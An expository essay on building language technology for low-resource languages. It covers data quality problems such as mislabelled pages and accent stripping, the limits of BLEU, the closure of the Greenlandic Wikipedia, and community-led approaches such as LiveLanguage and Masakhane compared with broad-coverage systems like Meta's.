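Developers collect much of their text automatically and trust the language label on each page. Bella and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lignos and colleagues, which found that researchers do not always know what their collections contain. A Wikipedia page may be a poor machine translation or be labeled with the wrong language. A system trained on such pages learns the errors, or even the wrong language. If the test sentences come from the same collection, the system can score well by repeating those errors.

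Developers then clean the text, and for English they often remove accents and "special" characters. In Hungarian, *kor* means "age", *kór* "disease", *kör* "circle" and *kőr* "hearts" (the card suit). All four become *kor* when a program strips the marks. A system may still work out the meaning from the rest of the sentence, but it cannot learn to spell Hungarian correctly, even from more text, because the program would strip the marks from that too.

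Developers who cannot read the output have to rely on automatic scores. The word-matching score BLEU, for example, ignores meaning. If the human translation of the sentence about a younger brother is *Az öcsém három évvel fiatalabb nálam*, the false version, *A bátyám három évvel fiatalabb nálam*, shares four of its six words. So does a true but vaguer version with *testvérem* ("my sibling") in place of *bátyám* ("my elder brother"). BLEU gives the two versions the same score, although any Hungarian reader would see that the false one is absurd.

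Mislabelled text is a data problem under Bella and colleagues' distinction, because better text would fix it. Stripping accents is a clearer case of built-in bias, because the procedure itself is at fault.

### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic, an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, shows how bad text can spread. According to the MIT Technology Review article *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), Kenneth Wehr, a German who had moved to Copenhagen to study the language, took over its Wikipedia edition and began by deleting almost everything. People who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all the articles, one of which gave Canada's population as 41. Eurac Research's *Greenland* adds that machine translation had filled the edition with grammatical errors and meaningless words.

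Wikimedia's Language Committee agreed to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. Its reasons, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, were that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades and that most articles were short or unintelligible. Nonsense produced by experimental machine translators, and later by tools such as Google Translate, could also misrepresent the language.

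Wikipedia is sometimes the largest online source of text in a language with few speakers, so developers who collect text from the web will probably include these pages. A translation system that learns from them will write worse Greenlandic, and its users may publish the results. The extent of the damage is hard to establish because developers seldom disclose enough about their training text to trace a mistake to a particular page, and a system trained on so little Greenlandic text would make mistakes anyway. Deleting the pages does not remove them from copies that developers already hold.

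Other Wikipedia editions have the same problem. Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that between 40 and 60 per cent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. This makes the number of Wikipedia articles, a common measure of how much text a language has online, less reliable. Bella and colleagues use this measure. In early 2023, Hausa, with 77 million speakers, had 21,190 articles, while Breton, with 200,000 speakers, had 78,361. If many of an edition's articles are machine translations, its speakers have even less usable text than the count suggests.

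The Greenlandic case also complicates the argument for participation. Anyone could edit the Greenlandic Wikipedia, but hardly any Greenlanders did. Eurac Research notes that Danish remains the language of advancement in Greenland, so people who write both languages well may have had more to gain from spending their time on other things.

### LiveLanguage

Bella and colleagues offer an alternative called LiveLanguage, built around the Universal Knowledge Core, their database that accepts meanings from any language. Under its ethics policy, local communities set the goals and keep the intellectual property. A project has six steps:

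1. A local institution decides the goals, then the languages and subjects, the people and the tools.
2. LiveLanguage supplies software, existing word lists and training.
3. Local people build the dictionary or other resource.
4. The local institution publishes and uses the results on its own terms.
5. If it wishes, it shares them with LiveLanguage.
6. LiveLanguage can then link the words to other languages and distribute them worldwide.

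The order matters because the goal determines the content. In an example from Bella and colleagues, teaching minority languages of the Italian Alps to children calls for everyday words and basic grammar. A project to preserve local culture might start with words for food. In the Alpine example, a university coordinates the work and local language centres recruit teachers, students and enthusiasts. Ownership also has a practical benefit, since people are more willing to work on something they will control and use.

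*Layers of technology in pluriversal design* (Koch, Bella and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that LiveLanguage's community work has so far been at the university level and that the project has not yet tried co-design, in which users help design the technology. A university can own a dictionary without giving ordinary speakers much influence over it. The University of Trento also still ran the central database in 2024, although its builders planned to hand it to a foundation with advisers from various language communities.

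### Steven Bird and Masakhane

The linguist Steven Bird begins by asking what a community wants. According to Bella and colleagues, he objects that Western researchers choose the goals for other people's languages and then supply technology to meet them, while speakers work at most as annotators or checkers. A community may not want a chatbot in its own language. Many people already deal with outsiders in a trade language such as Swahili, Hausa or Hindi, so Bird suggests using these languages as bridges to local ones. Bella and colleagues agree, but warn that using a bridge language can erase distinctions, just as translating through English does.

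Schwartz argues that researchers working with Indigenous communities should deliver something the community has asked for and report regularly to its governing bodies, as they would to a funding agency. This approach suits a small community with recognised leaders better than the hundreds of millions of people who speak Bengali.

Masakhane, a research network for African languages whose name roughly means "we build together" in isiZulu, puts more emphasis on who does the work. It tries to have local speakers build the systems and, where this is not fully possible, to pass on the skills. In 2020 it published translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, and people evaluated the translations for about a third of them. Human judgement catches errors that BLEU misses. But the network's researchers have already decided that the technology is worth building, a decision Bird would leave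 to the community.

Participation can also be superficial. *Beyond Good Intentions* (Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla, 2026) examined 100 papers on multilingual technology and low-resource languages. Serving a community was a stated goal in 55 per cent of them, but large technology companies clearly owned about 20 per cent of the datasets, models and other products. In the ACL's archive, the number of papers with at least 15 authors, a common format for participatory projects, rose from 9 in 2020 to 135 in 2025. People whose first paper there was one of these almost never published there again.

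The last finding is weaker than it looks because recent authors have had little time to publish again, some may publish elsewhere, and a teacher who checked translations may not want a research career. Still, being one of many authors on a paper is poor evidence of lasting influence.

### The case for adding many languages at once

Community projects will not reach thousands of languages soon. In the interview with Nevala, Helm accepts that these projects take more time, energy and local investment. A large multilingual model can apply what it learns in one language to related languages, so even a language that no university or funder supports may get a usable tool.

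Meta's 2022 translation project, No Language Left Behind, covered 200 languages, and its BLEU scores were on average 44 per cent higher than those of earlier systems. BLEU has the blind spot described above, but Meta also had people rate the translations and interviewed speakers of low-resource languages. Meta's 2025 speech recogniser covers more than 1,600 languages, and Meta reported fewer than ten character errors per 100 characters in 78 per cent of them. That leaves about 350 languages with ten or more. Even ten errors per 100, if they fell at random, would affect about four in ten five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). Such a transcript may help someone search an archive, but it would be dangerous in a medical record.

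African Next Voices takes a more local approach, with African research teams leading the project. By 2025 it had recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. If the grant covered everything, it paid about $240 per hour of speech, or $120,000 per language for an average of 500 hours. At the same rate, 7,000 languages would cost roughly $860 million, though many have too few speakers to record 500 hours. The grant paid for recordings, whereas Meta built a working speech recogniser, so the two projects do not compete directly. Meta relied on Mozilla's Common Voice and other organisations that collect speech with local communities.

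Error rates also don't measure who controls language data. Helm says that Māori speakers objected to the use of their language data without permission and developed a licence for Indigenous language data. Privacy law protects individuals, so it does little to protect a language that belongs to a group. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* reviews projects in Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut and describes similar struggles over control.

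Broad coverage and community work can be combined, but the Greenlandic case suggests a limit. Translation out of a small language mostly helps outsiders understand it, while translation into it lets people who cannot read the language publish in it. Since models are often better at interpreting text in poorly supported languages than at writing it, developers could release translation out of a language first and add translation into it once speakers approve.

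### What participation can repair

Speakers of a language are best placed to find errors that only someone who can read it would notice. They can reject a mislabelled page, point out that an accent mark changes a word, and judge whether a translation is accurate. These errors are then fairly simple to fix, although a developer may have to retrain the system.

Speakers' participation alone cannot fix a flaw in how a system is built. Swahili speakers can add their words for raw and cooked rice to an English-based database, but only its engineers can make it record them as separate meanings. Speakers also cannot stop a translation system from routing text through English, and if a tokeniser splits Odia text into many pieces, its developer has to build a new vocabulary. Redesign still needs speakers, because even a database that can represent every meaning needs someone to identify which words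 a language has for them.

Some problems are outside the control of both the research team and the community. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* reports that more than 6,000 living languages lack support in mainstream devices, operating systems, browsers and applications. Speakers can design a keyboard for their language, but the companies that make phones and operating systems decide whether to include it.
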